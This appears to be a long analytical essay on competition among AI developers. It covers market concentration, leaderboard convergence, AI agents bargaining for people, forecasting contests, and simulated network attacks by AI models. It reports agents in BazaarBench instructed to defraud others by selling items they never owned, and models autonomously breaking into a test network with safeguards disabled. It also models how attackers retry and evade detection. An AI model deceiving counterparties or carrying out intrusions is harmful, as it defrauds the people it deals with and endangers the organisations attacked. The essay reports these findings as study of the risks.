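Du found that the index for AI models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent. Akimitsu reports 1,149 for usage and about 490 for the developers that produce leading models. The index would be much higher for chatbots. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives estimated session shares for six of them, and ChatGPT's share alone would contribute about 6,500.

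| What the index counts | Date | Index | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated market shares (Du) | Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Estimated market shares (Du) | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter (Akimitsu) | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Leading models released (Akimitsu) | 2025 | about 490 | about 20 |
| Sessions on six chatbots (EconoTimes) | September 2026 | at least 6,500 | at most 1.5 |

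The index of 490 gives every release equal weight, so a developer with three unused models counts for more than a developer with one that sells well. The index shows that many organisations can build a leading model, but it does not measure who buys them. Du's market shares come closer to measuring that, but Du had no sales volumes and had to estimate the shares indirectly.

Du called the market "moderately concentrated" and saw less need for antitrust action, but that label relied on an old US threshold of 2,500. As Akimitsu notes, US agencies lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market to 1,800 in 2023, and Du's latest figure is above it. Concentration has still fallen substantially, which is the opposite of what we would expect if an early lead were enough to take the market.

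### A crowded leaderboard with lasting specialities

Competing models have also become more similar in performance. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studied LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings like those in chess, so a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64 percent of their comparisons.

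In data covering 422 models from 59 organisations, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the top also rose 2.4-fold, so the gaps didn't shrink just because the leaders released more models.

Developers improved most where they were furthest behind. When a developer trailed the leader by an extra 10 points in a category such as mathematics, its next release tended to gain an extra 4.8 points there. Random errors in the ratings could produce some of this pattern, because a developer whose model scored low by chance will tend to score higher with its next one. The researchers checked for this and concluded that it couldn't explain the whole effect.

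They also found that, after adjusting for each developer's overall strength, 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category were either above average in every quarter or below average in every quarter. Anthropic's models, for example, were always weaker in the general English category than their overall strength would suggest, and models from the Canadian company Cohere were always stronger in creative writing.

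Raman and colleagues built a model that helps explain why specialities can survive competition. For example, two developers might work on two equally important skills, coding and writing. A skill grows with the logarithm of the effort a developer puts into it, so each extra unit of effort helps less. The first developer gets four times as much from effort on coding as the second does, and the second has the same advantage in writing.

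With the costs in the researchers' example, each developer puts one unit of effort into its own speciality and none into the other skill. It then wins two thirds of comparisons in its speciality and loses two thirds in the other skill. A little effort on the weak skill would bring only half the benefit of a little more effort on the strong one, so neither developer wants to change. Their overall scores are equal, although their models are quite different.

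Specialities also change the result of limit pricing. Suppose half of the 100 million tasks are coding and half are writing. A's model is worth $1.05 for coding and $1.00 for writing, and B's is the reverse. Each developer can charge 25 cents and keep its own half of the market, because its rival can't profitably charge less than 20 cents. So two developers with the same average quality can both make money, which neither would if their models were identical.

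Usage has also spread out. On OpenRouter, the effective number of developers (the number of equal firms in the table above) rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Still, 70 percent of the tokens that the researchers could match went to models within 150 points of the leader.

The researchers caution that they haven't shown that leaderboards cause any of this. Another possible reason for the shrinking gaps is that LM Arena has become saturated, which would look like convergence between the models. It depends on what people notice when they compare two answers. If most models now answer ordinary questions well, voters may see little difference even when one model is much better at a programming job that takes days.

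### Paying for two models at once

If every buyer agreed on which model was best, few would pay for two. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian) reports that 16 percent of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share a year earlier. The October 2026 figures imply that at least 28.6 percent of businesses paid both, or half of those that paid for any AI.

Kharazian offers two explanations for the overlap. Engineers may prefer one model while the sales team prefers another, so the company buys both. Or companies may be trying out Anthropic before they choose one supplier. If so, the overlap should shrink as they decide. It seems to have grown, which favours the first explanation so far, though many trials could still be under way.

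Using two suppliers also makes it easier to switch. A firm with accounts at both can send 90 percent of its work to one developer this month and to the other next month without signing a new contract. Ramp would still count it as a customer of both. Such shifts may explain how Anthropic kept its lead in customers while OpenAI was gaining in spending. Having two suppliers also keeps prices down, because the firm can always move its work to the other one.

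### How one developer could still pull away

Kharazian found that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. The median firm in that top 1 percent spends $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. Most of the big spenders are similar, venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. If one model became clearly better at coding, much of the market's revenue could move to it quite quickly, even if most firms didn't switch.

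Training costs are a more serious problem for the idea that profits stay small. The first example assumed that both developers had already paid for training. Suppose instead that each must spend $20 million to train a new model, and both expect A's to be 5 percent better. B would sell nothing and lose its $20 million, so it doesn't train one. If buyers have no other option, A can then charge up to $1.05 per task and make $65 million after training costs, 13 times what the same 5 percent edge was worth in the first example. B is like the follower in the patent race, which quits because it expects to lose.

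Older models limit this danger. Suppose B drops out but still sells last year's model, which is worth 90 cents per task. A can then charge only 35 cents, which brings in $15 million a year, less than A spent on training. Open models have the same effect, since anyone with enough computing power can keep running them after their developer drops out. A leader in this position needs either a large improvement or several years of sales to recover its costs.

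Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed to this kind of risk in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic has promised to buy huge amounts of computing power, but its customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company was already profitable, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, but it needs to keep growing fast. Few companies can raise money on that scale, so high costs could leave the market with a handful of developers even if none of them has a secure position.

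Scarce chips also weaken price competition, but they don't necessarily help the developer with the best model. If A in the first example had enough chips for only 60 million of the 100 million tasks, B could serve the other 40 million at almost $1.00 each and make $32 million. B would make the same by winning all 100 million tasks at 52 cents, so it would have no reason to charge less than that. A could therefore charge 57 cents, sell everything it can produce and make about $22 million. Both would earn far more than before, and B would earn more than A, despite having the worse model, because it has more chips.

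When Anthropic first passed OpenAI in the spring of 2026, Ramp warned that Anthropic's users were facing outages and usage limits. It said a deal for more computing power with Elon Musk's SpaceX would help. Musk's AI business, SpaceXAI, grew from 4 percent of Ramp's customers in July to 6.3 percent in October. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to make the market a three-way race, partly because it has so much computing power.

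Much of the profit from scarce chips may go to the companies that make them. Akimitsu found that one firm supplied about 86 percent of AI chips and one manufacturer did about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory. These suppliers are in a strong position when several AI developers bid for their products.

Software built around a model can also make customers less willing to leave. More companies now use *agents*, AI systems that carry out several steps on their own, such as reading a file and then updating a database. An agent platform assigns tasks to the agents and controls what each one can access. Changing the model may take a minute, but moving permissions, connections and stored records to a new platform could take much longer.

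Marshall reports a VentureBeat survey from August 2026 that asked companies with at least 100 employees about their AI platforms. Of the 162 that named a main one, 33 percent chose OpenAI's, 24 percent Google's and 11 percent Anthropic's. Among companies using OpenAI's platform, 69 percent had made it their main one, compared with 38 percent for Anthropic's. So Anthropic could be ahead of OpenAI in paying customers and still be easier to replace.

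The survey is weak evidence, however. The respondents chose to take part, and many were from medium-sized companies outside technology. Microsoft led the April–May and July surveys, and Anthropic led in June. Companies are unlikely to change their main platform that often, so most of the variation probably came from differences in who answered. Many respondents also seem to want to avoid depending on one supplier. A third expected to combine a model developer's tools with outside ones by the end of 2026, and respondents' most common worry about letting a developer control their agents was having less freedom to change models and tools.

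Chatbots for the general public are the clearest exception to market share spreading across developers. ChatGPT had an estimated 61 billion of the 76 billion sessions on the six services in September 2026, and OpenAI's position in this market looks more like Google's in search. Many ChatGPT users pay nothing, so a rival can't easily win them with a lower price, and they have less reason than an engineering team to compare models every few months.

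## AI agents that trade for people: bargaining with a stronger or weaker model

A programmer with a slightly worse AI model than a neighbour's can still get nearly the same work done. The difference matters more when the two models bargain with each other, because any gain in price for one side comes out of the other's share.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents sell their belongings and buy other people's. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without checking with anyone.

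Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then exchanged the goods.

In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more on average than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were 12 to 13 percent of the mean price of $20.05. Some gaps were much larger. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

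The extra deals may have mattered more than the prices. Counting both the buyer and the seller in each deal, the average person in the real market took part in 5.4 deals, so two more is a big difference. People with Haiku would probably have made some of Opus's extra deals otherwise, since only one person can buy each item.

The participants were volunteers trading with their own colleagues, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market competitive. The two models were also far apart in capability, so we can't infer from the results what a 5 percent edge would do. Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the deals, so the price estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

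### How much a better bargainer can take

Suppose a seller would accept anything above $15 for a lamp, and a buyer would pay up to $25. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their combined gain, or *surplus*, is always $10. Two equally good agents might agree on $20, so that each side gains $5.

Now suppose both agents were Opus and the buyer's is replaced by Haiku. If this raises the price by Anthropic's estimate of $2.45, the seller gains $7.45 and the buyer gains $2.55. The price has gone up by only 12 percent, but the seller's gain is now nearly three times the buyer's. (With a wider range of acceptable prices, the same $2.45 would make less difference to the split.)

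Even a perfect bargainer couldn't get more than $25, because the buyer would walk away. At $25, the buyer neither gains nor loses from the deal. As long as a weak agent refuses bad deals, the most its owner can lose is the benefit of trading, whereas the weaker army in Lanchester's model of battle can lose every fighter it has.

Competition narrows the range further. If someone else offers a similar lamp for $21, the buyer won't pay more than that, so even the best seller's agent can add only $1 to the original price.

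### Why people didn't notice

After the experiment, Anthropic showed people their results from all four markets without telling them which model they'd had in each. It asked them to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

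The lamp example suggests a reason. A buyer willing to pay $25 is still happy to get the lamp for $22.45, and would see the disadvantage only by comparing that with the $20 price. Comparing whole bundles of different purchases is much harder. The sample was also so small that at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so people may sometimes be able to tell the difference.

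People who don't notice that a weaker agent is putting them at a disadvantage have no reason to switch, so the disadvantage can last. The agents may not notice or react either. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that dealing with the same customers repeatedly did little to keep expert sellers honest, because the AI customers didn't punish dishonesty.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to give everyone a basic agent service and to let agents deal only with others of similar capability, but suggests that a solution is unlikely to come easily. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) presents a more hopeful view of agents that compare prices and warn their owners about deceptive ones, provided these agents are widely available.

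### Where other experiments disagree

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. They compared DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, with three weaker models. When R1 was the buyer, the weaker models got 7 to 14 percent less as sellers than R1 did. When R1 was the seller, the weaker models paid only 1 to 2 percent more as buyers than R1 did.

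These are percentages of the price, and the effect on profit could be much larger. If the goods cost the seller 80 percent of the usual price, a 14 percent lower price cuts the seller's profit by 70 percent.

The seller's model therefore mattered far more than the buyer's, whereas in Project Deal the two mattered about equally. Bargaining started from the retail price, which may explain the difference. Both sides knew that price, and two R1 agents typically settled only 6 percent below it. A weak buyer could do only slightly worse than that without paying more than retail, but a weak seller could drop its price as far as its own costs.

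Liang and Xu (2026) disagree more fundamentally about whether the stronger model wins in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. They ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When both models came from the same company, the stronger one did better. GPT-5.2 kept 65 percent of the surplus when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, for an average profit of $931. When GPT-5-mini was the seller, it kept 48 percent, for an average profit of $680.

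When models from different companies bargained, capability was a poor guide to who would gain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was highly capable, but it kept just 27 percent of the surplus when it sold to the other two companies' best models. Liang and Xu concluded that the company behind a model was a better predictor of who would gain than the model's rank.

They also found that instructions mattered more than either. They told each agent how much value both sides would lose with every extra round of bargaining, which made some agents more patient than others. Their design explained only about 15 percent of the variation in the split, and patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained part. Owners can choose how patient to make their agents, so good instructions might make up for a weaker model.

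In Project Deal, people who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analysed a large competition between negotiating agents and found that dominant instructions did win a larger share of the value in completed deals, but didn't lead to more deals or create more value overall. The results may differ because the competitors wrote their instructions to win, while Anthropic's volunteers answered a short interview.

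*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 models by how much of the surplus they won when negotiating with one another. Apart from the effects of role and speaking first, a model's expected share depends on the difference between its skill score and its opponent's, as in Hirshleifer's difference formula with k = 1. The best model, GPT-5, scored 0.222 and the worst, ERNIE-4.5, scored −0.357. This implies a split of about 64 to 36, which is a real advantage for GPT-5 but far from the whole surplus. Newer models weren't always better, and GPT-5.2 scored well below GPT-5. Extra software that tracked the negotiation and planned each move helped the weaker models most, so their owners could close part of the gap without a better model.

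Capability brings only a moderate advantage, perhaps partly because models don't make full use of what they know. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents often worked out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use that knowledge to get a better deal. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models even made larger concessions when in a strong position.

A model's behavioral tendencies can also determine who gains. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had cheap models from four companies set prices as competing sellers. Google's Gemini tended to push prices up, while DeepSeek charged slightly less than Gemini and earned the most. Gemini's higher prices helped its rivals more than they helped Gemini.

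### When an agent accepts a bad deal

A weak agent can limit its losses only if it can recognise and refuse a bad deal. Liang and Xu told their agents to reject any contract that would lose money. The weakest group of models still agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and none for the strongest. In Zhu and colleagues' retail experiments, one small model went over its budget as a buyer in almost 12 percent of cases. Software that blocks any price beyond the owner's limit could prevent many of these losses.

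Fraud is harder to prevent, because the price may look reasonable. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents each and told 20 agents in each market to exploit the others. Those agents' average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly because they sold things they had never owned. Their victims ended up worse off than if they hadn't traded.

The researchers then recalculated earnings, assuming buyers who inspected an item would spot the problem and refuse to pay. Exploitative agents' earnings came to $18.18 a week, barely more than the $17.65 for agents with ordinary instructions. Inspection could therefore restore most of the protection that bargaining normally gives the weaker side.

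### Competing to be chosen

Bargaining starts only after a buyer has found a seller. If a shopper asks an AI assistant for the best moisturiser and it names one product, the other brands sell nothing to that shopper. A small edge can then decide which brand makes the sale, not just the price.

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three AI models to recommend skincare products from well-known brands and from brands the researchers had invented. In one experiment with 9,220 trials, they gave an invented brand advantages of different sizes. When the products differed only in brand, the models recommended the invented brand about 4 to 6 percent of the time. With the smallest advantage tested, they recommended it 64 to 80 percent of the time, depending on whether the advantage was in ratings, price, reviews or ingredients. Larger advantages added little. The researchers estimated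 that an extra 0.075 stars or a 7.3 percent lower price would give the invented brand an even chance.

But the results varied by model. With the smallest ratings advantage, the unknown brand won 92 percent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83 percent with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22 percent with Claude Sonnet. A slightly better product could take most sales among users of one assistant and a minority among users of another. Differences in taste can keep several competitors in business, but shoppers' choices become somewhat more alike when they all rely on the same assistant.

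Wording alone could also give a brand an edge, but the edge almost disappeared once every rival copied the tactic. When one invented brand added made-up clinical evidence to its description, the well-known brand's share of recommendations fell from 100 percent to about 20 percent. When all nine invented brands did the same, the well-known brand's share recovered to 94 percent.

### Reinvesting the gains

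Suppose two dealers start with $100 each. The one with the better agent makes $6 on every trade and the other makes $4. After 100 trades they have $700 and $500. However long they continue, the first will never have more than 1.5 times as much as the second.

If they instead put all their money into every trade and earn 6 and 4 percent, they have about $33,900 and $5,050 after 100 trades. The first dealer is then nearly seven times as rich as the second, and after 200 trades, 45 times as rich. The gap keeps growing even though neither dealer loses money. Most people selling old snowboards couldn't do this because they would run out of things to sell, but a shop can keep buying more stock.

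In *Market-Bench*, Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026) gave 20 AI models a simulated shop each and 22,500 units of money. In each of six rounds, the models bid for limited stock, set their prices and wrote a slogan. Shoppers were more likely to see shops whose slogans suited them, and they bought from the cheapest shop they saw. The models could use their profits to bid for more stock in later rounds.

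Wealth inequality tripled, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one agent has nearly everything. It rose from 0.07 to 0.21. The top four agents' share rose from 23 to 33 percent, and only about 40 percent of the agents were still active by the end. But no monopoly formed. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, stayed between about 800 and 1,000, equivalent to 10 to 12 firms of equal size.

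Profits were much more unequal than wealth because every agent had started with the same large sum. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash together made more than half of all the profit, while one model made nothing because it never made a valid bid. Early success mattered because agents that failed to get stock had nothing to sell, so they earned no money to bid with in the next round.

Six rounds may have been too few for a monopoly to form. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average profit would have brought its funds to about 59,000, enough to buy at most a fifth of the stock on offer in a single round, so it would have needed several times more money to shut out its rivals. But profit margins fell as the agents competed, and their rankings kept changing, so a longer contest wouldn't necessarily have ended with one winner.

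## Simulated network attacks: tasks in which every step must succeed

An intruder in a company's computer network has less room for error than an agent haggling over separate items, which can do badly on one and still do well on the next. Each step of the attack relies on the ones before it, so one failure may end the attack. On long tasks like this, a slightly more reliable AI model could succeed almost every time while a slightly less reliable one almost always fails.

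The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes an apparent jump of this kind. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had three OpenAI models try to break in without human help. The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

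| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. By early September it was about to release GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI's models therefore went from never succeeding to always succeeding within about three months.

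The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching or responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, roughly as if an attacker had already got inside, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). On the other hand, the institute did not plant a way in, as it had on its earlier networks. The institute also thought Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

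### How small gains in reliability multiply

Suppose an attack has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ends the attack. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

p^n

A model that is 99 percent reliable at each step completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, and a model that is 99.9 percent reliable completes it 90 percent of the time. A model with per-step reliability p has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps for the first model and 693 for the second.

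If two models have per-step reliabilities p1 and p2, the ratio of their chances of completing all n steps of a task is (p1/p2)^n. This is Hirshleifer's ratio formula with the number of steps as the elasticity. On a 100-step task the elasticity is 100, compared with 8 or 9 for Federer's tennis matches.

But an improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent is small only if we count successes. The better model makes a tenth as many errors and can handle tasks ten times as long, so the gain in task length is proportional to the reduction in errors.

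An earlier test network, The Last Ones, had 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If every step were equally hard and every error final, an increase in reliability per step from 96.3 to 98.4 percent would be enough to produce that improvement. With so few attempts, though, the difference between the two versions could easily be luck.

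Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some evidence that small gaps on single tasks can accompany a large jump overall. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 100 percent of individual network-attack tasks and Sol at 94 percent. A model with a 94 percent chance of success at each of 32 steps would complete all of them only 14 percent of the time.

### Do AI errors follow the formula?

The formula assumes that reliability stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model can't fix its mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how language models behave on long tasks. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so failures came from errors in carrying out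 the steps.

Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model's chance of a flawless run fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. At a constant 99 percent accuracy, that would have taken 69 turns.

The models made errors more often as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the invented answers were correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Errors therefore led to more errors, which makes a less accurate model fall further behind than the formula predicts.

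Recent models that reason before answering did not have this problem. When the researchers asked for many steps in a single reply, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, 432. If the models succeed half the time at those lengths, the formula implies reliabilities of about 99.97 and 99.84 percent per step. However, these models are from 2025, and the task was adding up numbers, which is very different from attacking a network.

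Later security tests suggest that long attacks depend on more than reliability at each step. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute found that open models were about four months behind the leading closed models on short security tasks but about seven months behind on simulated networks (The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*). If success on a long attack were just the product of the success rates at each step, open models that matched the leaders' reliability per step four months later should also match their success on long attacks by then. The institute considered the network result weaker evidence because it was based on fewer scenarios. The institute also couldn't tell whether models failed because they lacked security skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going.

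Zero Energy may not fit the formula well either. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its test networks before. Models that work this way for many hours probably recover from many failures. One stage may also have required original research that Sol couldn't do. Sol would then have had no chance of completing the attack, however reliable it was at the other stages. The jump could therefore reflect one new ability rather than many small improvements.

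### Trying again

If failure costs nothing, an attacker can start over. When each attempt has an independent chance q of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

A model with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt has a 99.4 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. In the 100-step example, the model with 99 percent reliability needs about five attempts to match the better model's chance of succeeding in one. Repeated attempts turn the gap in capability into a gap in cost, which matters less as AI gets cheaper. The two Astra models already differ mainly in cost on Zero Energy, where both always succeed but GPT-6.2 Astra does so for about 40 percent of the other's price.

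Repairing individual steps helps much more than starting over. A model that gets 90 percent of steps right has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If it can notice each failure and try the step up to three times, its reliability per step rises to 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9 percent, and it completes the task 90 percent of the time. That is as often as a model that gets 99.9 percent of steps right without retries. This works only if the tries are independent, since a model that lacks a necessary skill will keep failing at the same step.

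A security team can make failed attempts costly. Suppose that after each failure there is a probability d that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

q/(q + (1 − q)d)

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Attacker with a 5% chance per attempt | Attacker with a 50% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
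| 10% | 34% | 91% |
| 50% | 10% | 67% |
| 100% | 5% | 50% |

A tenfold edge disappears if the attacker can retry without penalty, but returns if the defender catches every failure. Each failure can reduce the attacker's ability to continue, as losses do in battle.

Zero Energy had no security team, so it doesn't show how often real defenders would catch these models. Irregular's results suggest that detection could still be a serious obstacle. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent on evasion tasks and Sol scored 51, so the newer model was hardly better at avoiding detection. It also failed to break into Irregular's fully hardened targets.

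Small chances of failure can compound for defenders too. A company that secures each of 100 possible entry points with 99 percent reliability has a 63 percent chance of leaving at least one open. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that defenders may become unable to afford the best AI for everything they protect, while attackers can still afford to target one part of it. But an intruder who finds an opening still has to complete the rest of the attack, and the defender can stop it by blocking any step that the intruder can't work around.

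### Can an attacker stay ahead?

Attackers can no longer use a software flaw once its owner fixes it. A better attacking model therefore gives lasting power only if it keeps finding flaws faster than defenders fix them, and defenders can often use the same model. For example, the AI Security Institute spent two weeks using frontier models to look for flaws in a test version of its own research platform. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let attackers impersonate other users.

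Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts defenders can use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker's AI can easily check whether an attack has worked, but a defensive measure often has no clear sign of success. A bad repair can also shut down the system it was meant to protect. So defenders may be unable to tolerate even one failed attempt, while attackers can often tolerate many.

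In September 2026, software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). But the attackers, often using cheap open models, were exploiting familiar weaknesses that organisations had failed to fix, which doesn't require a better model than everyone else's.

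AI developers have tried to give defenders a head start by releasing models in stages. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws. LRQA's *The Defenders Window* describes this programme and a similar one at OpenAI as a turning point for security. Axios reported that OpenAI also planned to restrict Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

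The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose open models take seven months to catch up. If defenders fix 10 percent of the remaining flaws each month, 48 percent of the original flaws will be left when everyone can find them, compared with 8 percent if they fix 30 percent a month. Restricting access also favours the organisations that get it, although a repair to widely used software can protect all its users.

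### Keeping a discovery secret

Weaknesses in cryptography can be much harder to repair. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company had independently found flaws in encryption methods that parts of the internet rely on. The flaws are in the mathematics, so users may have to replace the methods rather than just fix a program. The companies recommended moving to *post-quantum* standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

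The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The main argument for this secrecy is that publishing would help attackers before most people could switch. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are hurrying, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. Switching also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded.

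The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) raises the concern that knowledge of these flaws is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. People who know the flaws may be able to read or forge what others think is secure, and outsiders can't judge how serious the danger is. Official statements haven't settled the question. On 2 December the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in one notice, but a statement it issued with two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat.

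Secrecy may not last long, because if two companies found weaknesses independently, others may too. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to continue the research, but it doesn't by itself justify publishing a working attack.

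Publishing an attack is easier to defend when nobody depends on the method being attacked. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July, describes attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code, although subtler results still need expert scrutiny. Willison (2026) quotes Green's view that the move to post-quantum methods is the perfect time for such public research, since it could give people confidence in the replacements.

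In December the companies announced the problem and the remedy but withheld the method. The announcement gives defenders a reason to act without giving attackers the method, but rivals now know there is something to find. The advantage of knowing the method should shrink as organisations switch to the remedy, though it will persist longest against those that are slowest to switch.

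## AI against people: forecasting contests and paid work

One mistake can end a network attack, so near-perfect reliability is extremely valuable there. It is worth less in forecasting, because even a perfect forecaster can't know how a coin will land. AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters in 2026, and both face this limit. The value of an edge then depends on the payoff rule, since an edge that hardly changes a forecasting score can still earn a bettor a lot of money.

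### The 2026 contests

People and AI systems can both enter the Metaculus Cup, a contest on the website Metaculus to estimate the chances of future events, such as whether a company will file to sell shares by a certain date. On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes led the summer cup with 661 points, 40 more than the best human, and AI agents held five of the top ten places, as de Neufville reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). When the cup ended in September, AI systems took the top two places. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

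The cup results may slightly overstate the bots' skill, because Metaculus adds up points across questions and a bot can easily answer all of them. Metaculus also runs a closer comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The table shows the professionals' average lead, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Round | Professionals' lead per question |
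|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 points |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 points |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 points |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 points |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 points |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 points |

On a yes-or-no question, the lead is 100 times the natural logarithm of p1/p2, where p1 and p2 are the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. A 20-point lead is like giving the actual outcome 61 percent when the other team gives it 50 percent, and a 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50.13 percent.

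The summer result is a statistical tie, since two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart about 94 percent of the time. People did better in the individual rankings, where four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

### The limit on everyone's score

Another common measure is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event's true chance is p and the forecast is q, the average score is

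p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Skill can reduce only the last term. The term p(1 − p) is *irreducible*, because it remains even when the forecast is exactly right.

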